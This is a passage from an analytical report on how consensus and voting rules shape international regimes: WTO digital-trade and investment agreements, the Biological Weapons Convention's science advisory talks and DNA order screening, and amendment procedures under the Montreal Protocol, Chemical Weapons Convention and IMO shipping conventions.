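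The United States and Brazil shared some of these concerns, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The American delegation said the text "is not a WTO agreement". Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role was consistent with international law and WTO practice, and told the participants to settle the agreement's status with the other members. The participants circulated written answers to India in September, but the United States repeated its criticism in October. The European Union defended Okonjo-Iweala.

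The United States reportedly stayed out of the agreement to keep its freedom to regulate at home (Borlini, 2026, *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*). Its ambassador to the WTO said in May that any future negotiations there would be plurilateral, so it accepts coalitions in general, but it objects to WTO officials serving one that the membership has not approved. China has joined the agreement and wants it in force soon. India never took part in negotiating it.

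It is unclear whether the consensus rule alone kept this agreement out of Annex 4. The participants make up only 40 per cent of the membership, so they could not have won even a simple majority vote by themselves. Some other members might have voted to let them proceed, but India, Brazil and Pakistan were all asking questions, and nobody has published a count of supporters.

By July the group had 67 participants. They hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). National procedures may make that difficult. Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement in October that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

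### The lapsed ban on digital customs duties

In May 1998 WTO members promised to continue "not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". The promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, covers transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films. It was temporary, and ministers usually renewed it at their conferences, about every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that members could not enforce it through the WTO's dispute system and never agreed on what it covered. Indonesia, for instance, held that it protected only the transmission, not the value of the film or program being sent.

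The moratorium cost governments little in 1998, when people bought few products online. As trade in films, music and software moved to the internet, some developing countries began to see it as costing them customs revenue. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block the moratorium's renewal and gave way only in the last days of the conference. Two years later ministers agreed that it would expire at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

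The existing rule would lapse on that expiry date unless every member agreed to keep it, so a single objector could end it by refusing a new text. Normally, an objector in a consensus body preserves the existing rule, since nothing changes without its consent.

In Yaoundé the United States first wanted to make the moratorium permanent, then offered to accept an extension until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. India and South Africa had earlier insisted on letting the moratorium expire but were by then willing to compromise. Brazil argued that artificial intelligence and 3D printing were changing digital trade too quickly for a long commitment, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that Brazil also wanted progress on agriculture in return. The conference ended in the early hours of 30 March without a decision.

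The American ambassador, Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*, said that 164 members had supported the compromise and two had not. If that count is right, the longer extension would have passed under majority voting. But the United States also used a veto when it refused the two-year extension that Brazil would have accepted. A business lobbyist quoted in GTR's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules* blamed the United States and India for the collapse, which shows how hard it is to assign responsibility when several governments can each block a deal. The disagreement was small, since the proposed extensions differed by less than three years.

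Brazil's side lost more from the failure than the American side did. The United States had offered to extend a separate moratorium on intellectual property complaints in which a government has broken no rule but another claims to have lost benefits it expected. Several developing countries, including India, wanted to keep that protection, which the United States considered harmful. It lapsed along with the ban on digital duties. The offer also included technical help for poorer countries and language on the digital divide. The United States withdrew all of this after the General Council meeting of 6–7 May.

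At that meeting Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil still objected. The United States and 22 other members then promised that from 8 May they would not charge the duties on one another's transmissions. The group had 25 members by September, including the European Union, Japan and Britain. The October General Council also ended without a decision on restoring the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

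The two coalitions cover different countries. If an American company sells a film online to a customer in France, the sale falls under the joint promise. A Chinese company's sale to the same customer will fall under the Agreement on Electronic Commerce once the agreement takes effect and both sides have ratified it. Neither arrangement covers a sale from the United States to China, or from either of them to India. Some other pairs of countries have banned the duties in separate trade agreements, as the United States has with most of its main partners.

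Little has changed in practice so far. No member charged such duties while the moratorium existed, and Jose did not expect governments to start immediately, because a download doesn't pass through a customs post where an official could value it. The lapse could matter more later, if governments find a workable way to collect the duties.

### One objector to the investment agreement

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement is a much clearer case of a single-state veto. It asks governments to publish their rules for foreign investors, simplify the paperwork and cooperate with investors. It does not open any sector to foreign companies, protect investments from expropriation or let investors sue governments, as Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal explain in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network).

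India, South Africa and Türkiye originally objected to listing the agreement in Annex 4. South Africa dropped its objection first, and Türkiye followed in Yaoundé, to a standing ovation. Financial Afrik (2026) reports that 165 of the 166 members then supported a listing. The figure comes from accounts of a ministerial session, not a recorded vote, and Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, qualifies it with "reportedly". But the European Union's ambassador also said in July that "virtually all members but one" had wanted the agreement in the WTO.

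At that point 129 members had joined the agreement, including 92 developing countries. If the count of 165 is right, another 36 were willing to list it even though they had not joined. Almost any voting rule short of unanimity would have admitted the agreement, so the consensus requirement blocked it.

India argues that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate, and that adding agreements negotiated by only some members would erode the organisation's basic principles. Neither objection has much to do with the agreement's content. Many developing countries had already fought proposals for WTO rules on investment in the early 2000s, and in 2004 members dropped the subject from their main round of negotiations.

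Supporters often answer that India has already made similar reforms at home. Mehta (2026), in *India's WTO Paradox*, sees India's resistance to both agreements as at odds with its domestic policy. This does not really address India's objection, because a government can like a set of rules and still worry that the way they were adopted will be used later to adopt rules it dislikes.

The participants have said they will look for "practical pathways" to apply the agreement, and they may take the same route as the digital trade group. They would lose less than that group by staying outside Annex 4, because a government can simplify its own permits without any treaty. Outside funding doesn't depend on a listing in Annex 4 either, and the European Investment Bank has announced €300 million connected with the agreement.

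| Arrangement | Participants | Legal route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Agreement, 1996 | 29 at first, later more than 80 | Members' own tariff schedules | In force since 1997 |
| Agreement on Electronic Commerce, 2024 | 67 | Separate application after members refused a listing | Needs 45 ratifications |
| Joint promise on digital customs duties, 2026 | 25 | Joint statement | Applied since 8 May |
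| Investment facilitation agreement | 131 supporters by September | Listing in Annex 4 | Blocked by India |

### What poorer members could lose

Kelsey, an emeritus law professor at the University of Auckland, makes the fullest case against these coalitions. She argues that if a group can negotiate without a mandate, apply the result without consensus and still use WTO staff, its members have no reason to seek the consent of the others. Powerful countries can then choose which subjects get new rules. Talks on digital trade advance because rich countries and China want them to, while talks on farm subsidies remain stalled.

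Narrow agreements also reduce weaker states' bargaining power, as Benvenisti and Downs argued. India, for example, wants more freedom to buy and store grain for its public food programmes, but it has little to offer the United States or the European Union in return if they can obtain digital rules without its consent.

Countries that join later also have to accept rules that others wrote. India's experience with the Information Technology Agreement helps explain its caution. India joined in 1997 and later blamed the tariff cuts for serious damage to its electronics manufacturers. It stayed out when other members extended the agreement to more products in 2015.

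The European Union replies in EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026) that any member could attend the digital trade talks and that the agreement places no obligations on outsiders. Both points are legally correct, but attending takes specialist staff, and small delegations complained in October that they could not keep up even with the WTO's meetings on its own reform.

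A stronger reply is that many poor countries disagree with those who claim to defend them. By September the investment agreement had the support of 94 developing countries, including 29 of the least developed. In October 2026 Trade β Blog observed that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, although two-thirds of its members had joined the investment agreement.

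Withholding consent has also gained countries little recently. Brazil did so on digital duties and got nothing on agriculture in return. The United States needed Brazil's consent less than it would have in 1998, because it could protect most of its digital trade through other agreements. Each coalition that succeeds outside the consensus rule weakens the next objector in the same way, so India has good reason to resist even an investment agreement it finds harmless.

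India may be changing its approach. On 16 September 2026 it circulated principles for "guardrails" that members would agree on before adding any plurilateral agreement to WTO law. A few days earlier the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes India and China, had called for "appropriate pathways" for such agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India is softening or only wants to appear more flexible.

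The paper contains principles but no actual safeguards, and India submitted it to the wider talks on WTO reform, which could take years. The European Union does not want the investment agreement to wait for those talks. Members also want to keep deciding by consensus, so any one of them could block any safeguards too.

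## Science advice under the Biological Weapons Convention and the screening of DNA orders outside it

India could keep an investment agreement out of WTO law even though the agreement would not have bound India. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a few governments have held up the creation of a committee of scientists to advise the parties on new research, though its advice would bind nobody. Outside the convention, companies that make DNA to order have checked orders for dangerous sequences since the 2000s, mostly without a law that requires it.

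### A ban without inspectors

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and has about 190 parties. Its negotiators left out inspections, largely because the Soviet Union refused them. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many governments doubted that such weapons had much military use. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union later secretly built the largest known biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

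Inspections would be difficult even if every government cooperated. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and because bacteria multiply, a state doesn't need a stockpile that inspectors could count. The convention therefore has no list of banned organisms. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that a state may hold any organism or equipment for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, but an inspector would have to judge a laboratory's intentions.

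In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a protocol on verification. By early 2001 its chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could make its approach work. The United States argued that inspectors were unlikely to catch a cheat but might learn the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The group worked by consensus and broke up that August without agreeing even on a report.

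The other governments could have finished the protocol without the United States, as supporters of the mine ban had done with their treaty four years earlier. They didn't try, probably because the protocol would have left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry. China and Iran also still objected to parts of the draft. Disagreement among governments therefore did more than the consensus rule to stop the protocol.

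Governments have since partly swapped positions. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) rejects the claim that nobody can verify compliance, and China called for a binding protocol in November 2025. At talks in August 2026, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in a passage on verification. It is promoting its own verification scheme, which would use artificial intelligence, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Russia and China may risk little by supporting a protocol as long as they can expect the United States to oppose one.

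### The working group and its objectors

The parties review the convention every five years. In 2022, after more than two decades of deadlock, they set up a working group open to all of them. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reprints the group's mandate, which covers seven subjects, including verification, national laws and help for a country under biological attack. The parties gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and it has to adopt its report by consensus.

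The parties also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one to give scientific advice and one to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries care more about the second. The two mechanisms have become so closely linked that the parties are unlikely to adopt one without the other, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

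In 2024 many delegations wanted to approve both mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia blocked the plan by interpreting the mandate in a way that most other governments rejected. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a joint paper, but a special conference would also have needed consensus.

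Russia did not oppose scientific advice as such. Two months earlier, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) had listed a scientific advisory committee among Russia's own proposals. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes Russia as using procedural objections to block substantive discussion, but also states that outsiders have no clear idea what Russia wants from the convention.

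Iran's objections are older and more about content. It wants the group to treat every part of its mandate equally, so it is wary of a deal that delivers scientific advice and little else. Iran and several other countries also see sanctions and refused export licences as breaches of the convention's promise to share biology for peaceful uses. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. Iran blocked consensus at the 2016 and 2022 review conferences until the others had weakened the texts considerably.

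The United States backed the special conference in 2024, but by August 2026 it was raising objections of its own. It opposed letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union, pay into the fund for cooperation. The Netherlands replied that without EU money it was unlikely to contribute either. The United States also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that it had supported in 2022. In the discussion of how to choose the scientific advisers, it was the only delegation to refuse any mention of geographical or gender balance, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

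Most delegations support the package as a whole, so the consensus rule is the main obstacle to the science mechanism. A committee that can only give advice takes nothing away from the states that dislike it. The disputes over verification and export controls are substantive, and a vote would not settle them. By tying these subjects together, the parties have let the harder disputes delay the science mechanism.

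### How a text can be 93 per cent agreed and still fail

The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, marks draft text green if delegates have agreed on it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have agreed on it only informally. CBW Events reported that about half of the draft was green at the end of the December 2025 session. Green and yellow text together made up 75 per cent of the draft in February 2026 and 93.5 per cent on 21 August.

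States have accepted the green text only on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole. If they don't, no government has to stand by any part of it. The outcome therefore depends on the last few per cent, and the share of text already agreed is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be. In August Meyer set aside three of the most divisive subjects (the role of consensus, the powers of the parties' annual meeting, and sanctions) so that delegates could work on easier passages. This raised the share of agreed text without bringing the parties any closer on those subjects.

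Suppose ten disputes remain and the parties have an 80 per cent chance of settling each one. If the disputes were independent, the chance of settling all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because one bargain can settle several disputes and diplomats often save their concessions for the final night.

But a government can also use the links between disputes to withhold agreement on text it doesn't object to. On 18 August, Meyer asked delegates to approve a sentence about choosing up to ten reserve experts for the science mechanism. Russia named no fault in the sentence but refused to mark it as agreed until another delegation accepted a paragraph in a different part of the report. It gave the same answer about how to appoint the mechanism's leaders. The exchange is recorded in a machine transcript, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of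 the Working Group*. Russia defended itself by saying that others were doing the same thing. During the December session, CBW Events had remarked that someone in the room could hardly tell delay from blocking.

### The dispute over how the advisers would work

Some governments initially wanted a small board of experts and others wanted a body open to every party, so the draft includes both. Each party could name one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would meet for six days a year and write findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions.

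Delegates still disagree on whether the advisers must reach consensus. The October 2025 draft required both bodies to adopt their reports by consensus but let them include minority views. An expert who can publish a dissent has much less reason to block a report, but could still do so. The experts would serve as individuals, but governments would nominate them, so a government that wanted to stop a report might be able to do so through its nominee. Russia wants to keep the words "by consensus", and Germany has insisted on leaving them in brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on.

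Requiring a scientific panel to agree could do the most harm when governments most need a warning, because early evidence about a new technique is usually thin and good scientists will read it differently. The panel might wait for better evidence or report only what nobody disputes. At a discussion held in August by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026), members of other advisory bodies recommended recording dissent openly. One model was the 25-member science board of the chemical weapons treaty, whose parties can also vote when consensus fails. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for an independent body that can consult outside experts as needed.

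Governments also argued over how often the advisers should report, and to whom. Russia wanted reports to go to the five-yearly review conference, which considers new science under the convention. Britain answered that a mechanism that "saves up five annual reports" would be of little use. Panama and Singapore also asked for yearly reports. Iran wanted everything the smaller committee wrote to pass through the Review Group, where every party can have an expert.

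On 19 August the delegates agreed on a compromise. The Review Group will report to the parties every year, and the review conference will receive a compilation of five years' reports. This gives Britain the annual report it wanted and sends the committee's reports through the larger Review Group, as Iran wanted. Germany had already warned that this route might delay the committee's reports by a year, because in the October 2025 draft the Review Group meets early in the year and the committee meets afterwards.

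The table shows how that draft's timetable would apply to a hypothetical discovery in January 2029, assuming that the annual meeting is each December and the next two review conferences are in 2027 and late 2032.

| Rule | When governments would receive the advice |
|---|---|
| The annual meeting can add a topic and receives the committee's report directly | December 2030 |
| The committee's report must first go through the Review Group | Early 2031 at best |
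| Only the review conference considers reports | Late 2032 |
| Only the review conference can add the topic | December 2033 |

Even the fastest version takes almost two years, because nobody can assign a January discovery to the advisers until December. A temporary group could work faster. Under the October draft, the chair could propose one in writing, and it would go ahead unless even one party objected.

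Biology can change a lot in two years. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete virus genomes designed by artificial intelligence. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and could have medical uses, but Meyer cited such work when he opened the August 2026 session. The price of made-to-order genes has fallen from several dollars per letter of DNA in the early 2000s to less than ten cents, so many more laboratories can afford to build what they design.

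Slow advice would still help smaller parties, many of which have few specialists to ask about a new paper, whereas the United States or China can ask its own scientists within days. An assessment by experts from every region might also be more persuasive to governments that distrust American or Russian claims, if they believe the advisers are independent. Canada told the August session that scientists routinely declare conflicts of interest, while Russia feared that false accusations of bias could be used to block experts' work. India suggested making the declarations voluntary.

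### The last session, 7 to 11 December 2026

When its August session ended, the group had one five-day session left. This tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December in Geneva, according to UNODA, and the parties' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* notes the progress on scientific reporting but describes controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested.

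If the group adopts its report, the parties still have to approve the mechanisms by consensus at the 2027 review conference. Meyer wants the report to let some decisions take effect immediately at that conference. Otherwise the conference might only start another process, and the parties would have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to act on the results.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) expresses doubt that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered whether another forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. Scientific advice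 could help investigate alleged attacks under the protocol, and because the protocol contains no promise of cooperation, nobody could demand a matching cooperation mechanism. The poorer countries that want cooperation would lose most from such a move.

Delay also means losing trained delegates, because diplomats change posts every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, only a handful of those delegates were still taking part.

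### Companies that check DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In 2006 James Randerson, a journalist at the Guardian, ordered a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a home address. Companies and governments were already worried about such orders, and many firms now screen them. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist looks at any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA.

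Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply common rules for both checks. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes. Outsiders have trouble verifying this figure because companies seldom publish how much DNA they sell.

IBBIS, a foundation in Geneva that began work in 2024, offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism so that small companies can screen orders without buying a commercial system. UNIDIR reports that the foundation's tools cover more than fifty regulatory frameworks, which suggests how fragmented the rules are. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, a standard for gene makers that includes screening. The standard is voluntary, but a university or a government can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet it.

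None of these arrangements needed the consent of Russia, Iran or the United States, and their organisers can change them quickly. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They told the software makers in confidence, and within about ten months most of the systems had an update. Wassenaar's members, by comparison, took four years to correct their control on intrusion software. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published the Microsoft results in the journal Science in October 2025. The updated screening software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The team made none of the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

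A test of the companies themselves had worse results. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless on their own, and turning them into a live virus would have taken considerable skill. But the result suggests that a company with a screening system can still miss an order from someone trying to evade it.

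Even with 80 per cent of the market, the consortium may not keep dangerous DNA from the few buyers it wants to stop, because, as with export controls aimed at a single country, they need only a small part of the world's supply. A customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. In July 2025 the White House proposed that companies share information about suspicious customers, which would make this harder, at least among those that took part. Companies that don't screen save the cost of software and specialists, an advantage that matters more as the price of DNA falls. Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by making short pieces of DNA on their own machines.

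Only governments can require every company to screen, and by 2026 few had tried. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in 2025. President Trump then ordered that policy replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require suppliers to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a biotechnology law, which would apply across the EU if the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

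Export law already covers part of the trade in synthetic DNA. Members of the Australia Group control exports of genetic material from listed pathogens, so a company in one of those countries may need a licence to send certain sequences abroad, but not to sell them at home.

Screening targets individuals and small groups that have to buy their DNA. A government with its own laboratories can make its own, so even screening every order would do little to reveal a state programme like the Soviet one.

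## Treaties that adapt by vote in ozone, chemical weapons and shipping

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention need consensus even to set up an advisory committee. Treaties on the ozone layer, chemical weapons and shipping have roughly 100 to 200 parties each, yet governments can change the treaties' technical rules without everyone's agreement, and the changes take effect without a new round of ratifications.

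### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its 198 parties include every UN member, and they can change it in two ways. An amendment can add chemicals or new kinds of duty, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already lists, and it needs no ratification.

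Article 2(9) sets out the procedure for adjustments. Expert panels assess the science, the available substitutes and the costs at least every four years. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the parties meet, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The parties must then seek consensus. If they fail, they can vote "as a last resort", and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties, normally six months after they receive notice, according to the provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

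The original voting rule favoured the industrial countries, which used most of the chemicals, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that test with the two group majorities. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the parties, so they could reach two-thirds on their own, but they also need the votes of more than half of the roughly 50 others. Neither group can impose cuts on the other, and no single state can block cuts.

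The parties agreed on adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. In December 1995 they lowered developed countries' limit on HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, and the change took effect the following August. The lower limit applied only to countries that had ratified the 1992 amendment, which introduced the controls on HCFCs. In 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments needed no ratification, but the amendment, which required licences for trade in the chemicals, applied to each state only after it had ratified the amendment.

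The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. UNEP's list does not record how they adopted each one, but specialists on the treaty generally describe all of them as consensus decisions. The possibility of a vote may still have discouraged holdouts, but its effect is hard to separate from the Protocol's other advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, a fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' costs, and parties could not trade the chemicals with states that stayed out. Skipping ratification had a clearer benefit, because tighter limits could take effect within months.

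### Votes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. If they cannot reach consensus at their annual conference, they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote after a 24-hour delay, though for years they rarely needed to.

On 4 March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. A second exposure nearby on 30 June led to a death. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of agents the Soviet Union had developed, and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

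The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, could confirm that a chemical attack had happened but had no general instruction to name the attacker. A joint OPCW-UN team had named those responsible for attacks in Syria until late 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Britain and ten other states then asked for a special conference of the treaty's parties, where Russia had only one vote. On 27 June 2018 the conference adopted the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which required the OPCW's staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. It also let them help any other party investigate an attack on its territory.

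The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. McLeish records in *Chemical weapons* that China, India, Iran and South Africa voted no with Russia, and that the conference had first rejected five amendments. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame.

The losing side then opposed funding the new work. In October 2018 the budget received 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, with five against and eight abstentions, which left it one vote short of the required two-thirds of all members. The full conference adopted the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27. Abstentions do not count in the conference, so governments could no longer help defeat the budget by abstaining.

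By mid-2019 the new team was investigating nine incidents in Syria, although the Syrian government refused its coordinator a visa, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. In April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. A year later the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) described the suspension as largely symbolic. The parties restored those rights in July 2026, after the Assad government fell, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Voting thus allowed the parties to name attackers despite Russia's objection, but it could not make Syria admit investigators.

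It also left lasting resentment. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that parties were increasingly calling votes instead of talking to each other. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes, according to Ukrainian National News. It has nevertheless stayed in the treaty.

### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical list

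The convention has a simpler procedure for changing its technical annexes, including the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The table compares the deadlines in *Article XV Amendments* with the dates of a proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands to list two families of Novichok agents.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A party sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general | None | 16 October 2018 |
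| The director-general evaluates it | 60 days after the proposal | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days after the proposal | 14 January 2019, in favour |
| The change passes if no party objects | 90 days after the recommendation | One party objected |
| After an objection, the conference decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect for all parties | Normally 180 days after notice of approval | 7 June 2020 |

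Without the objection, the listing could have taken effect in about October 2019, so one state delayed it by roughly eight months. In a consensus body, that state could have blocked it for good. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) does not name the objector, but Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia opposed the proposal until the other states accepted its list of additional chemicals. Russia had dropped one disputed group from that list in September. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus, the first changes to the annex since the treaty took effect.

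Judging by the June 2018 vote, the supporters probably had enough votes to list the agents without Russia's agreement. That gave Russia a reason to settle while it could still get something in return. The supporters also gained from a settlement, because a state that has agreed to a list is less likely to dispute it later.

The listing required parties to declare Novichok agents and accept inspections, and no party had to ratify it, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains. The agents were already illegal as weapons, because the convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as one.

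The ban itself is much harder to change. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Opponents of the 2018 decision argued that naming attackers required such an amendment, which Russia could have blocked alone.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once had to wait for governments to accept each change to its safety rules. Many never did, even when they had no objection. In 1974 governments wrote a new safety convention, SOLAS, which treats silence as acceptance of most technical changes.

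Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, states first adopt an amendment, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The amendment then takes effect on a set date unless too many parties object. Under the pollution convention, MARPOL, objections from one-third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, block an amendment, according to LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary*. Under explicit acceptance, two-thirds of the parties, together holding half of the tonnage, must send formal notice that they accept.

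Suppose a convention has 120 parties and, after the vote, 60 accept an amendment, 30 object and 30 do nothing. Leaving tonnage aside, the amendment takes effect under tacit acceptance because fewer than 40 parties objected, but fails under explicit acceptance because it needed 80 acceptances.

A state that objects is usually not bound by the change, but its ships still have to meet the new standard in the ports of states that accepted it. The tonnage test gives more power to countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands.

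### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for cargo ships that steer themselves or that people control from shore. It covers navigation, communications, cybersecurity, fire safety and rescue, among other subjects. Every ship must have a master, who remains responsible for it but need not be on board.

The code is still voluntary, so tacit acceptance does not yet apply to it. States have been able to use it since 1 July 2026. Governments expect to adopt a binding version as part of SOLAS by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The 18 months between those dates match the convention's minimum of one year for objections and six months of notice. The IMO's safety committee was due to start organising the trial phase in December 2026.

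Work on the subject began in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), so the binding rules will have taken about 14 years if they arrive on time. Tacit acceptance shortens only the last stage. Governments still have to work out what makes a crewless ship safe, and few such ships are in service to learn from. The voluntary period gives governments time to learn before the rules become law, and shipbuilders already have a common text.

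### The postponed shipping emissions framework

The IMO also tried to use its amendment procedure for a much larger measure, the Net-Zero Framework, which was to become part of MARPOL's Annex VI on air pollution. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The framework would limit emissions from ships' fuel, charge owners who exceeded the limits, and put the money into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

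Governments approved the draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. Adoption that October needed a two-thirds majority of the parties to the annex, according to ENGINE's *US rejects adoption of IMO’s Net-Zero Framework*. The United States opposed the framework and said it was considering sanctions, visa restrictions and port charges against countries that supported it. In a submission quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*, it also called for explicit acceptance, arguing that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships, reported that this dispute hardened the division among delegates.

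On 17 October Singapore proposed a one-year postponement and Saudi Arabia called for a vote. The proposal passed by 57 to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*. Postponement needed only a simple majority, so it was easier to win than adoption. But the framework's supporters may not have had the votes to adopt it anyway. The 49 states that voted against postponement were only 46 per cent of those voting, although some of the 57 may have supported the framework but wanted more time.

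By May 2026 the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, thought the talks were "back on track", and governments planned to resume the postponed session on 4 December. The session did not resume, and the regular committee continued its own meeting that day instead. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that a preparatory group had failed to agree on a text and that several delegations argued that Annex VI could not include compulsory payments at all. Dominguez explained that forcing a decision could make later work on the detailed rules harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

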